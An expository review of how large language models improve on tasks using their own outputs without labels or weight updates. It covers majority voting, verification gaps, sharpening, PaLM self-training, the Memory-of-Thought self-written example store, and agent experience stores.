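# Self-improvement from a language model's own knowledge, without labels or fine-tuning: what the evidence shows

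## What it means to improve without labels or weight changes

In research on large language models, self-improvement means that a model gets better at a task using text it has written itself. The usual ways to improve a model require labels, which are correct answers from outside the model, mostly from people, and they change the model's weights. Since 2022, a number of researchers have claimed that a model can improve without one or both of these. In the version that uses neither, the model writes answers, worked examples or rules, and a program saves them and adds them to the model's prompt to try to improve its performance on later tasks.

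### A fixed model and the text in front of it

A language model takes a text prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities using billions of stored numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller collection of examples. Those examples normally carry *labels*, which are correct answers or judgements of quality that come from outside the model.

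A language model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$. The weights determine the function $p$, but the user chooses $x$. If the user puts extra text $s$ before the question, the model computes $p(y \mid s, x)$, which can be a very different distribution even though the weights are the same. In prompting with examples, for instance, the user pastes a few solved problems above the new one, and the model continues the pattern. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. PaLM got 17.9% right when the solved examples showed only the final answers, and 56.5% when the same examples also showed the steps of reasoning.

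A *store* is text that a program keeps outside the model to automate the choice of $s$. *Retrieval* is the step that picks which entries go into the prompt for a given task. The store affects a fixed model only through $s$, so deleting the store leaves the model unchanged.

### One name for three things

The term "self-improvement" is loose. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and they explicitly allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models (models that score answers) inside the loop. That is a sensible definition for someone who studies automation. It is little help to someone who wants to know where an improvement came from, because at least three sources can produce the same rise in a test score:

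- *Better use of what the weights already contain.* PaLM's jump from 17.9% to 56.5% is mostly of this kind. The examples taught it no new arithmetic, though people did write the text that brought the arithmetic out.
- *Information from outside.* A failed software test, a reward from a simulated environment or a page from the web can rule out answers that the model would otherwise have accepted.
- *More computation per question.* Drawing forty answers and combining them costs forty times as much as drawing one. The gain lasts only as long as someone pays for it.

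*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates two of the effects in a small exact experiment with no neural network. A search program repairs a tree of logic gates until a checker accepts the result. On the larger of the two test sizes, blind search needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. When the checker also returned an input on which the attempt failed, with the correct output, the average fell to about ten. Both searches could solve the same 2,187 problems. That number had risen from 81 only when the program was allowed to edit a different set of gates. Under a tight budget of checker calls, the added feedback would have greatly improved scores, which could easily have been mistaken for an ability to solve a wider range of problems.

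### Why reprocessing adds no evidence

Suppose a model answers a question a hundred times, criticises its answers and writes down a lesson. Let $A$ be the right answer, $M$ the weights together with the question, and $Z$ everything the model has written. The model produces $Z$ from $M$ and some random numbers, and the random numbers have no connection with $A$. Once $M$ is fixed, then, $Z$ and $A$ are independent, and a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

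$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; M).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The hundred answers and the lesson contain no evidence about $A$ beyond what was already in the weights and the question. Saving $Z$ in a store doesn't change this, but saving a test result with it adds new evidence, because the test result depends on $A$ in a way that doesn't go through the model.

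Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem and explain self-improvement by proposing that models contain "hidden knowledge" that a single run often fails to reach, so that the obstacle is computation. The theorem describes an ideal observer with unlimited computation, who can extract everything $M$ implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same information as its plain text in the theorem's sense, although a human reader can predict a good deal from the plain text and nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption makes the information usable without adding to it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that more computation can improve access to the information in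 the inputs but cannot add to it, whereas observation or independent verification brings in new information.

Better access to what a system already has could be worth a great deal, even with no new information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games from the rules and no human games. The rules are short, and in the classical sense they already contained everything AlphaZero learned. But the comparison makes the prospects for language models look better than they are, because the rules of a board game also determine who has won. This gave AlphaZero a perfect way to judge every game it played against itself, whereas a language model reviewing its own answer to a history question has only the same weights that produced the answer.

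### Checking against producing

One account of how the second look could help is that checking an answer may be easier than producing it. A filled-in sudoku takes a minute to verify and much longer to solve. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity one can measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of a model $f$. A checker $g$ gives each answer $y$ to question $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution,

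$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in true score:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $g$ is $f$ itself. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then $0.32/(0.32+0.24)$, or 57%, of the accepted answers are right, which is a gap of 17 points over the original 40%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero no matter how strict the checking was. If it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate, the gap would be negative.

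Early evidence suggested that models are better at checking answers than writing them. In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked small models to write a sentence from a few given words and then to judge whether such sentences met the request. Judging was more accurate than writing, by about 15 percentage points for the two smaller of three models. But these raw accuracies are hard to compare, because a yes-or-no judgement is easier to get right by luck. If a model is wrong nine times in ten, a checker that rejects every answer scores 90% without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

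Song and colleagues' measure avoids that problem, and their results vary much more. On arithmetic, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring, while the smallest models had none. On 4-by-4 sudoku, where theory would predict the largest advantage, only the biggest models gained. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering by its own checks added 17 points. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for all four Qwen-2 models tested. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned each model on the answers it had accepted, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, and a large batch of attempts became less likely to contain a right one. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers and so converged on wrong ones.

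The trivia result is an average over many questions, so it may hide a gap on some of them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual gaps between verifying and producing an answer from computational ones, such as sudoku, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising good prose. It reports training eight open models on invented facts and finding that the ability to verify a fact consistently appeared before the ability to produce it. The gap appeared at intermediate levels of exposure, since a model with too little exposure could do neither and one with enough could usually do both. A difference from the trivia study that matters more here is that Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could accept a true statement and reject a false one that someone else had supplied. In self-improvement, the model writes the false statements itself, so they are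 ones it already treats as plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a changed fact produced the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a model in that state cannot choose between the two by checking them.

### Sharpening

The other account starts from the model's own preferences among its answers. Huang, Block and colleagues define *sharpening* as any process that moves a model toward the answers it rates most highly. With $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the original model and $r_{\text{self}}$ for a rating computed from that model alone, a sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives approximately

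$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The simplest rating is the log-probability of the whole answer, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. If $y^\star(x)$ is the answer with the highest rating, a model is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened when it puts probability at least $1-\delta$ on $y^\star(x)$ for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

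One way to shift probability toward a model's likelier answers is to raise every probability to a power above 1 and rescale the results to sum to 1. With a power of 3, a 60-40 split between two answers becomes 77-23.

The definition of sharpening doesn't mention correctness. Sharpening helps if the model's most probable answers tend to be right, which has to be tested empirically. Huang, Block and colleagues found that this often holds. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers frequently beat the ordinary method of taking the likeliest token at each step. The researchers also proved that the number of samples needed depends on *coverage*, the average over questions of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)$, where $y^\star(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to question $x$. If that answer has probability 1/20, it turns up about once in twenty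 samples, and no method that uses only samples and their probabilities can avoid the dependence on coverage in general.

Experiments that train a model on its own signals show what happens when the condition fails. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on confidence with rewards based on agreement among samples. All of them sharpened the model's initial distribution, and performance rose and then fell. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the engineering. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one such method requires that good answers already have useful probability and that confidence go with correctness on the tasks in question. A model with fixed weights avoids the collapse seen in training, but a prompt full of its own earlier answers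 can also sharpen its distribution, and whether that helps depends on the same two conditions.

The two accounts overlap. Sharpening uses the model's rating as the check, and the generation-verification gap measures what the check is worth.

### Five votes

Majority voting is the simplest case, and one can work it out by hand. The calculation goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) notes. Ask a model the same question five times, with two possible answers and independent samples, and keep the answer that comes up at least three times. If each sample is right with probability $p$, the vote is right with probability

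$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

For $p = 0.6$ the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. For $p = 0.4$ the sum is 0.317. More votes widen the difference:

| Samples | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |

The procedure is the same in every column. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already leans toward. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if its probability is below 50%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, with enough samples, a right answer beats a wrong one if the model is more likely to produce it, and loses if the model is less likely to.

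The left column applies only if the model has a 60% chance of being right on each question; an average score of 60% on a test is not enough. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives the extreme case of a model that is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting doesn't change its score. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, its average is also 60%, but five votes lower it to about 58%, and unlimited votes to 50%. Liu also derives a test from two calls per question: three votes are certain to help if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Counting these pairs requires labeled questions.

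Measurements on hard questions look more like the mixture than the table. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over all 64 raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. However, it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because the gains on the other questions were larger. Agreement among the samples was also a poor guide to whether the winning answer was right. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's winning answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

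The same is true of judgements. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a model judged whether coding work met written criteria. On the one-fifth of the criteria where it was usually wrong, single calls were right 10.5% of the time, votes over three calls 6.5%, and votes over seven calls 2.4%. (Votes over nine calls were never right, but this was guaranteed because the same nine calls were used to sort the criteria.) Repeated self-grading therefore does not correct a wrong belief, which matters for stores whose entries the model grades itself.

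### The claim of October 2022

The paper that made the claim prominent used fine-tuning. Huang, Gu and colleagues had PaLM write 32 chains of reasoning for each question in a benchmark's training set, with the answers withheld. A program found the majority answer to each question and kept every chain that led to it, whether or not that answer was correct. They then fine-tuned PaLM on those chains, and its accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

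Both of those figures include majority voting at test time. With a single answer per question, accuracy rose more, from 56.5% to 73.5%, which is almost what voting alone had achieved on the original model. Most of the single-answer gain therefore seems to come from the model learning to give the answers it would have reached by voting, without needing extra samples. The rise to 82.1% with voting goes beyond that effect. On GSM8K, unlike on Bahuguna's science questions, strong agreement was a good sign of a correct answer, which helped because wrong majorities added little noise to the training data.

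A less famous experiment in the same paper did not change the weights. The model wrote its own worked examples, which replaced the human-written ones in the prompt. With a vote over 40 samples, accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 70.1% without examples and 74.4% with the human-written ones. Many of the model's examples were probably wrong, since the method that produced them answers only 43.0% of GSM8K questions correctly. Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute the accuracy to variety, because they used 80 generated examples across 20 prompts, while the human set had eight. Later systems, including Memory-of-Thought, extended this approach by storing such answers.

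Some readers objected that the fine-tuning method was semi-supervised learning under a new name. Researchers had for decades trained models on their own confident predictions for unlabelled data, and the paper lists this practice, self-training, as related work. Defenders replied that semi-supervised learning starts from some true labels and that this method used none. It did use a very small number, because the prompts that produced the training data contained a few human-written problems with correct solutions, which are labels.

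Unlabelled questions are an outside input as well. When the researchers gave PaLM ten real questions and had it invent the rest, accuracy with voting reached 78.1% instead of 82.1%, so the real questions accounted for about half of the gain. The choice of baseline can matter even more. Someone who set 82.1% against the original model's single-answer 56.5% would credit self-improvement with 25.6 points, of which voting alone supplies 17.9. A claim of improvement without labels therefore calls for an inventory, whether the method changes weights or fills a store:

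| What to ask of any such system | The answer for Huang, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which questions came from outside? | The benchmarks' own training questions, without answers |
| Which examples? | A few worked solutions by people, with correct answers |
| Which outcome signals? | None in training; a majority vote took their place |
| Which other human-written text? | Four prompt formats, one with an instruction to think step by step |
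| Which settings did people tune, and on what? | The sampling temperature (how random the answers are) after fine-tuning, picked from four values by accuracy on GSM8K and a reading test |
| What was the comparison? | The same model before fine-tuning, with voting on both sides for the main result |

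## A model that stores its own worked answers: Memory-of-Thought

The 2022 experiment with PaLM used the same 80 self-written worked examples for every test question. Memory-of-Thought, a system from Fudan University, stores thousands of self-written answers and picks four to suit each new question. In *MoT*, Li and Qiu (2023) present it as the first system to improve a model's reasoning through a memory, with no annotated data and no change to the weights. Their main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that outsiders could prompt but not freely retrain. A large part of the appeal of such a method is that it can be used on models like this.

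### Passages and examples that the model writes for itself

The simplest way to use self-written text is without storing it. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) tested a method they call generate-then-read, in which InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote a background passage about a question and then answered the question with that passage in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, from 57.5% to 59.0% on TriviaQA and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions, three sets of factual questions. Passages found through Google gave 28.8%, 58.8% and 20.4%, so the model's own passages did about as well as a search engine's. Yu and colleagues note that their method adds no outside information. They argue that writing a document is closer to what the model did in training than answering a bare question is, so the model makes better use of the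 knowledge already in its weights.

*Self-Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Open-Domain QA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) goes further by having a model write passages, questions, answers and explanations from scratch. The resulting question-answer pairs then serve as examples for other questions.

Auto-CoT, introduced in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), starts from real questions without answers. It sorts a benchmark's questions into clusters, takes a typical question from each, and has the model solve it using the prompt "Let's think step by step". The model then sees these solutions as examples when it answers the benchmark's questions.

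Zhang and colleagues turned to clusters after a more obvious method did worse than choosing examples at random. They first gave GPT-3 the eight most similar questions from the same benchmark, with GPT-3's own solutions. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, GPT-3 scored 82.8% this way, against 86.2% with eight questions picked at random. With no examples, it got 128 of the 600 wrong. Of those 128, it still got 46.9% wrong with similar examples, but only 25.8% with random ones.

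In one of their cases, the problem is to find how long a chef will take to cook the rest of 15 potatoes when 8 are done and each takes 9 minutes. The similar examples were other potato problems, in which GPT-3 had worked out the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. With those in the prompt, it made the same mistake and answered 135 minutes. With unrelated examples, one of them also wrong, it gave the right answer, 63. Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity". On GSM8K and AQuA, two other arithmetic benchmarks, they could use solutions from annotated training sets, and similar examples did better than random ones by 0.4 and 3.5 points, respectively.

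### Filling the store

Memory-of-Thought also retrieves similar examples, so it needs a way to keep wrong ones out. Li and Qiu filter them out before any test question arrives, in a stage they call pre-thinking.

For each unlabelled question, the model receives a few worked examples and writes 16 separate solutions. Li and Qiu set the sampling temperature to 1.2, which makes the solutions vary more than usual. A program takes the majority answer, picks at random one of the solutions that reached it, and discards the others. It then measures how much the 16 answers disagreed. If $p(a)$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a$, the measure is the entropy

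$$u = -\sum_{a} p(a)\,\log p(a).$$

The program stores the question and its solution only if $u$ is at most 0.3. With natural logarithms, the unit of $u$ is the nat, and some possible outcomes look like this:

| Answers among the samples | Entropy in nats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 samples, split 4 to 4 | 0.69 | rejected |
| 8 samples, split 7 to 1 | 0.38 | rejected |
| 8 samples, all giving the same right answer | 0 | stored |
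| 8 samples, all giving the same wrong answer | 0 | stored |
| 16 samples, split 14 to 2 | 0.38 | rejected |
| 16 samples, split 15 to 1 | 0.23 | stored |

At the setting Li and Qiu used, the formula therefore keeps an answer if at least 15 of 16 samples agree on it. They report that entropy identifies correct answers slightly better than the majority's share of the votes, which Huang and colleagues had used for PaLM. That may be true at looser settings, but at this one the two measures can select exactly the same answers.

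A rule this strict removes nearly all the errors that the model makes inconsistently. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the chance that at least 15 of 16 samples agree on it is about 0.3%. If it gives that answer 95% of the time, the chance is 81%. The errors that reach the store are therefore mostly consistent ones, which sampling the same model again would not expose. On DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, Li and Qiu found that stricter filtering left more accurate entries, though they acknowledge that some mistakes remain. The filter uses agreement among samples rather than the model's grading of its own answers, which could be biased in their favour.

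The share of questions the program kept varied widely by subject. It kept 19,334 of AQuA's 97,467 questions, about a fifth, but nine in ten on a common-sense test where the model has to pick out the absurd sentence from a pair. Across all ten datasets, Li and Qiu started with about 354,000 questions and kept about 158,000. The model wrote 16 solutions to each starting question, about 5.7 million in all, to prepare for fewer than 9,000 test questions.

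### Choosing four entries

At test time, a program has to find a handful of useful entries among thousands. It divides the store into four clusters of similar entries and takes one entry from each, so that the four examples do not all resemble one another. Within a cluster, the choice has two stages:

1. An *embedding model*, a small separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers, compares the new question with every entry in the cluster. The ten closest go forward.
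2. GPT-3.5 reads those ten questions, without their solutions, and names the one that would help it most.

GPT-3.5 then receives a prompt containing the four chosen questions with their stored solutions, followed by the new question, and writes its reasoning and answer. Leaving the solutions out of the second stage saves money, and Li and Qiu found that this hardly changed which questions were chosen.

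Li and Qiu print in full one case from AQuA in which GPT-3.5 selects an example from ten candidates. The problem to be solved is when two machines will have made ten yo-yos, if machine A makes one every 6 minutes and machine B makes one every 9. Four of the candidates are almost the same question about two machines, Y and Z, with different numbers. GPT-3.5 chose another, in which machine A makes 350 widgets an hour, machine B makes 250, and the problem is to find how long they need to make 900. Both problems can be solved by adding the two rates. GPT-3.5 could presumably do this already, and the example put the method in the prompt when it was needed.

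The store doesn't change after pre-thinking. GPT-3.5 writes every entry from the same starting examples, and answers to test questions are never added. A false entry can make a test answer wrong but can't produce more false entries, so errors can't compound over many rounds, as they can in a store that grows.

### Results on ten datasets

Li and Qiu tested Memory-of-Thought on arithmetic, reading, common sense, factual questions, and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The ordinary method in the table gives the model a few fixed worked examples. For the last row, they used true labels to remove wrong entries from the store.

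| Prompt for GPT-3.5 | Average of ten datasets | DROP | OpenBookQA (common sense) | FactCK (checking claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 60.1 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary worked examples | 65.5 | 57.6 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Memory-of-Thought | 69.2 | 65.7 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Memory-of-Thought with true labels | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

Memory-of-Thought's main gain is 3.7 points, from 65.5 to 69.2, and it beat ordinary examples on all ten datasets. Some of the individual gains are small. On AQuA, for example, a gain of 4.4 points means 11 more correct answers out of 254. Two older OpenAI models, tested on four of the datasets, gained between 2.2 and 5.1 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

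However, ordinary worked examples are not always the best prompt without a store. On four of the ten datasets, including DROP, GPT-3.5 did better with no examples, and on OpenBookQA it scored 82.0 when it saw examples but answered without reasoning. Memory-of-Thought's average gain shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.2 when it is compared with the best of Li and Qiu's four prompts without a store on each dataset. That comparison is somewhat harsh, since nobody would know in advance which prompt was best.

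Memory-of-Thought also needs more calls to the model. Ordinary prompting takes one call per test question, while Memory-of-Thought takes five (four to choose examples and one to answer). Voting also uses extra calls, so Li and Qiu tested whether the store still helps when both methods vote, using OpenBookQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and WikiQA (factual questions). With a single answer each, the store's average advantage on these three datasets was 3.0 points. With voting, averaged over three temperature settings, it was 2.7 points with 8 samples and 2.5 with 16. Most of the gain remained, so the store provides a benefit that voting does not.

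Voting without the store sometimes did as well or better. On WikiQA, GPT-3.5 with ordinary examples and a vote over eight samples scored between 69.6 and 70.8, depending on the temperature, while Memory-of-Thought with one answer scored 68.0. The two were about level on OpenBookQA, and Memory-of-Thought was ahead on BoolQ. Voting would often work as well for someone who can make a few extra calls per question but doesn't have a hundred thousand questions to build the store from.

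True labels would have added another 2.1 points on average, so agreement among samples delivered about two-thirds of the gain possible with every wrong entry removed. The proportion varied considerably between datasets. Labels added only 0.2 points on the hardest of the three inference sets, but on FactCK they raised the gain from 1.6 points to 6.0. Agreement may be least useful for checking factual claims, because a model that has learned something false can repeat it 16 times, while arithmetic mistakes tend to vary between attempts. Song and colleagues' trivia results also suggest this.

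### When a relevant example helps

Li and Qiu also drew entries from the store at random, to separate the effect of having self-written examples from the effect of choosing them well. On DROP, GPT-3.5 scored 57.5 with random entries, 57.6 with ordinary examples and 65.7 with retrieved entries. GPT-3.5 had written both the random and the retrieved entries, and both had passed the same filter, so the difference of 8.2 points comes from how well they matched the question. With no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 62.2 (see the table above), so four poorly matched examples lowered its score regardless of who wrote them.

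Relevance mattered less on BoolQ and WikiQA, where random entries gave 2.0 of the 3.8 points gained and 1.1 of the 2.8, respectively. On DROP, most of the benefit of retrieval came from the embedding model, which reached 64.7 without GPT-3.5 helping to choose entries. Letting GPT-3.5 choose helped more on the hardest inference set, where it raised the score from 53.3 to 55.2.

These results seem to conflict with the potato problems, where similar examples did worse than random ones. *Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) helps to reconcile them. It tested GPT-3.5 by having it invent different kinds of examples before solving a problem. Averaged over GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 52.4% with relevant examples, 55.7% with random mathematical ones, and 54.9% even with random questions about biology.

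Relevant examples were harder to generate correctly. Qin and colleagues checked 50 of each kind by hand on MATH and found that 62% of the relevant ones had correct answers, against 86% of the random ones. They then had GPT-4, a stronger model, supply the answers, which raised accuracy on MATH from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant examples but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random ones. On GSM8K the two kinds gave almost the same accuracy, so relevant examples don't always help more, even when their answers are correct.

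A relevant example, correct or not, influences the next answer more than an irrelevant one, so the filter is essential to Memory-of-Thought. When Li and Qiu removed the filter, performance fell slightly below that of ordinary examples on some datasets, including OpenBookQA and FactCK. The filter may also explain why retrieving similar examples worked for Memory-of-Thought but not for Auto-CoT, where Zhang and colleagues retrieved unfiltered solutions, each from a single attempt.

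### What came from outside

Memory-of-Thought uses no annotated dataset, as Li and Qiu claim. The inventory for PaLM's fine-tuning can serve here as well:

| What to ask of any such system | The answer for Memory-of-Thought |
|---|---|
| Which questions came from outside? | About 354,000, without answers, from the same ten benchmarks as the test questions |
| Which examples? | In the main setup, a few worked solutions for each dataset; people wrote most of them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning where no published set existed |
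| Which outcome signals? | None; agreement among samples took their place |
| Which other models? | A ready-made embedding model for the first stage of retrieval |
| Which settings did people tune, and on what? | The filter threshold and the number of clusters, after trials on OpenBookQA |
| What was the comparison? | The same model with ordinary examples, one answer each; voting on both sides for three datasets |

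The method also works without human examples. Li and Qiu repeated the process on four datasets using only the prompt "Let's think step by step" at both stages, and the store still improved scores on all four, by 4.0 to 12.3 points. The largest gain, on OpenBookQA, mainly reflects a low baseline, since a vote over eight answers, with no examples and no store, reached about the same score.

Li and Qiu used some labels to choose the threshold, because they compared settings on OpenBookQA, one of the ten test benchmarks, and that comparison requires the right answers. This small leak probably made little difference, since thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 performed about equally well. With 16 samples, 0.2 allows no dissenting answers, 0.3 allows one, and 0.4 allows two if they match each other. Li and Qiu then used 0.3 on the other nine datasets without further tuning.

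The most important input is the question set, which contains unanswered questions of exactly the same kind as the test questions. Many are close variants of one another, as the machine problems show. The set could be much smaller, since a tenth of the store was enough to beat ordinary examples in Li and Qiu's tests. But they built a separate store for each dataset and left retrieval across datasets for later work, so their results don't show how much a store would help with a new kind of task.

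### Attempts that a simulator has judged

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) applies the same idea to agents, which are models that act in several steps and see the result of each. Its best-known test is ALFWorld, a simulated house in which the agent types commands to find and move objects. The agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, starts with 18 records of tasks solved by people. It attempts 3,500 training tasks and stores a raw record of each success. Before each decision, a program retrieves the six most similar records. On held-out tasks, the success rate rose from 73% to 89%. Gains were smaller in two other environments, from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% in a game of combining elements.

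In a NeurIPS paper, Sarukkai and colleagues describe agents that learn from their own successes "without human intervention". But the signal of success comes from outside the model. At the end of each attempt, the environment returns a reward of 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 if not, and only attempts with a reward of 1 are stored. The stored records also contain the environment's replies to every command, which add outside information about how the simulated house behaves.

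The gain is large by most standards. For comparison, GPT-4o, a bigger model, scored 88% with the 18 human records alone. Most of the improvement came early, with the agent reaching 84% after 100 training tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues also compare the store with allowing extra attempts. An agent with only the human records solved 87% of tasks within two tries and 92% within three, but it must be told at test time whether each try succeeded. The agent with the store needs that feedback only during training, which is an advantage when a failed attempt can't be undone.

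Even perfect knowledge of the outcome did not keep every bad lesson out. An agent can make poor decisions and still finish the task, and some records of success led to failures when the agent reused them. Repeated runs of the same procedure also produced stores of noticeably different quality. Sarukkai and colleagues responded by scoring each record by what happened when the agent used it. If task $i$ ended with outcome $o_i$ (1 or 0), and a program retrieved record $\tau$ a total of $f_i(\tau)$ times during that task, then

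$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}.$$

A record retrieved six times in a task that succeeded and twice in one that failed scores 0.75. For each training task, they kept only the successful record with the highest score. They also grew five stores in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. Together, the two methods raised the success rate on ALFWorld to 93%, but both depend on further rewards from the environment.

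### Stores without an outcome signal in 2026

Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, tested the idea on hard mathematics, without a simulator to grade the answers. The model received problems one at a time, stored each with its own worked answer, and reused the most similar stored example on later problems. Accuracy rose from 45% to 46.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, on 500 competition problems. It fell from 50% to 38.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. The test was less favourable to the method than Li and Qiu's because the model retrieved only one example and its store began empty. Still, the results suggest that one worked answer to a hard problem often contains little that applies to the next.

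Dorovatas and colleagues' own method replaces text with short strings of trained numbers placed before the question. The main model stays fixed, and majority votes provide the training signal. With this method, Llama reached about 51% on the 500 problems. However, a separately trained verifier chooses between the answers produced with and without the memory, so the system draws on more than the model's own knowledge.

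*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) is a closer successor to Memory-of-Thought. It stores text and uses agreement among the model's answers to decide what to store. It breaks solutions into steps and stores general instructions for individual steps, such as simplifying an expression by substitution. The model first answers each new problem ten times. If enough answers agree, the system treats the majority answer as correct, explores further solutions and extracts instructions from them. Otherwise, it uses the stored instructions to guide a search for a solution and takes a vote at the end. The language model's weights never change, but small separate networks learn which instruction to use at each point.

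Tong and Gong tested GPT-4.1-mini on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year. The full system scored 66.4% on the 2024 problems and 60.3% on the 2025 problems. With the store and the selection switched off, it scored 59.3% and 53.3%. These are averages over several runs, and each gain of 7 points amounts to about two problems. The gain depended on how much computation went into filling the store. With half as many exploratory solutions per problem, the system scored 60.7% and 51.3%, roughly the same as without the store and the selection.

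MILES uses labels in the same way as Memory-of-Thought. Tong and Gong decided how much agreement counts as confident based on the model's accuracy on a small validation set, which required correct answers to measure.

Agreement was a less reliable guide on the harder problems. On the 2024 set, 1 of the 18 majority answers that the system trusted was wrong, compared with 4 of 17 on the 2025 set. When Tong and Gong retrained the selection networks without those 4, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 60.0%. Their explanation is that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps. A hand check of a small sample supported this, although steps from wrong solutions scored lower on every measure. Four wrong answers are too few to establish that such errors are harmless, but the result gives a reason to store steps instead of whole solutions. With whole solutions, a wrong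 final answer goes into the prompt along with the steps that led to it.

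## Asking a model to correct itself with no outside feedback

Memory-of-Thought accepts an answer if the model repeats it often enough, without having the model review what it wrote. A more ambitious approach is to have the model criticise its own answer and write a better one. If this worked reliably, a store could hold corrected answers and lessons from mistakes without anyone supplying labels. Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from March 2023, made this approach popular, but they differ greatly in how much outside information they use.

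### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model to answer, criticise and revise. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the task and $y_0$ the first answer. In round $t$, the model writes feedback $f_t$ on its latest answer, then a revision $y_{t+1}$:

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{revise}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t).$$

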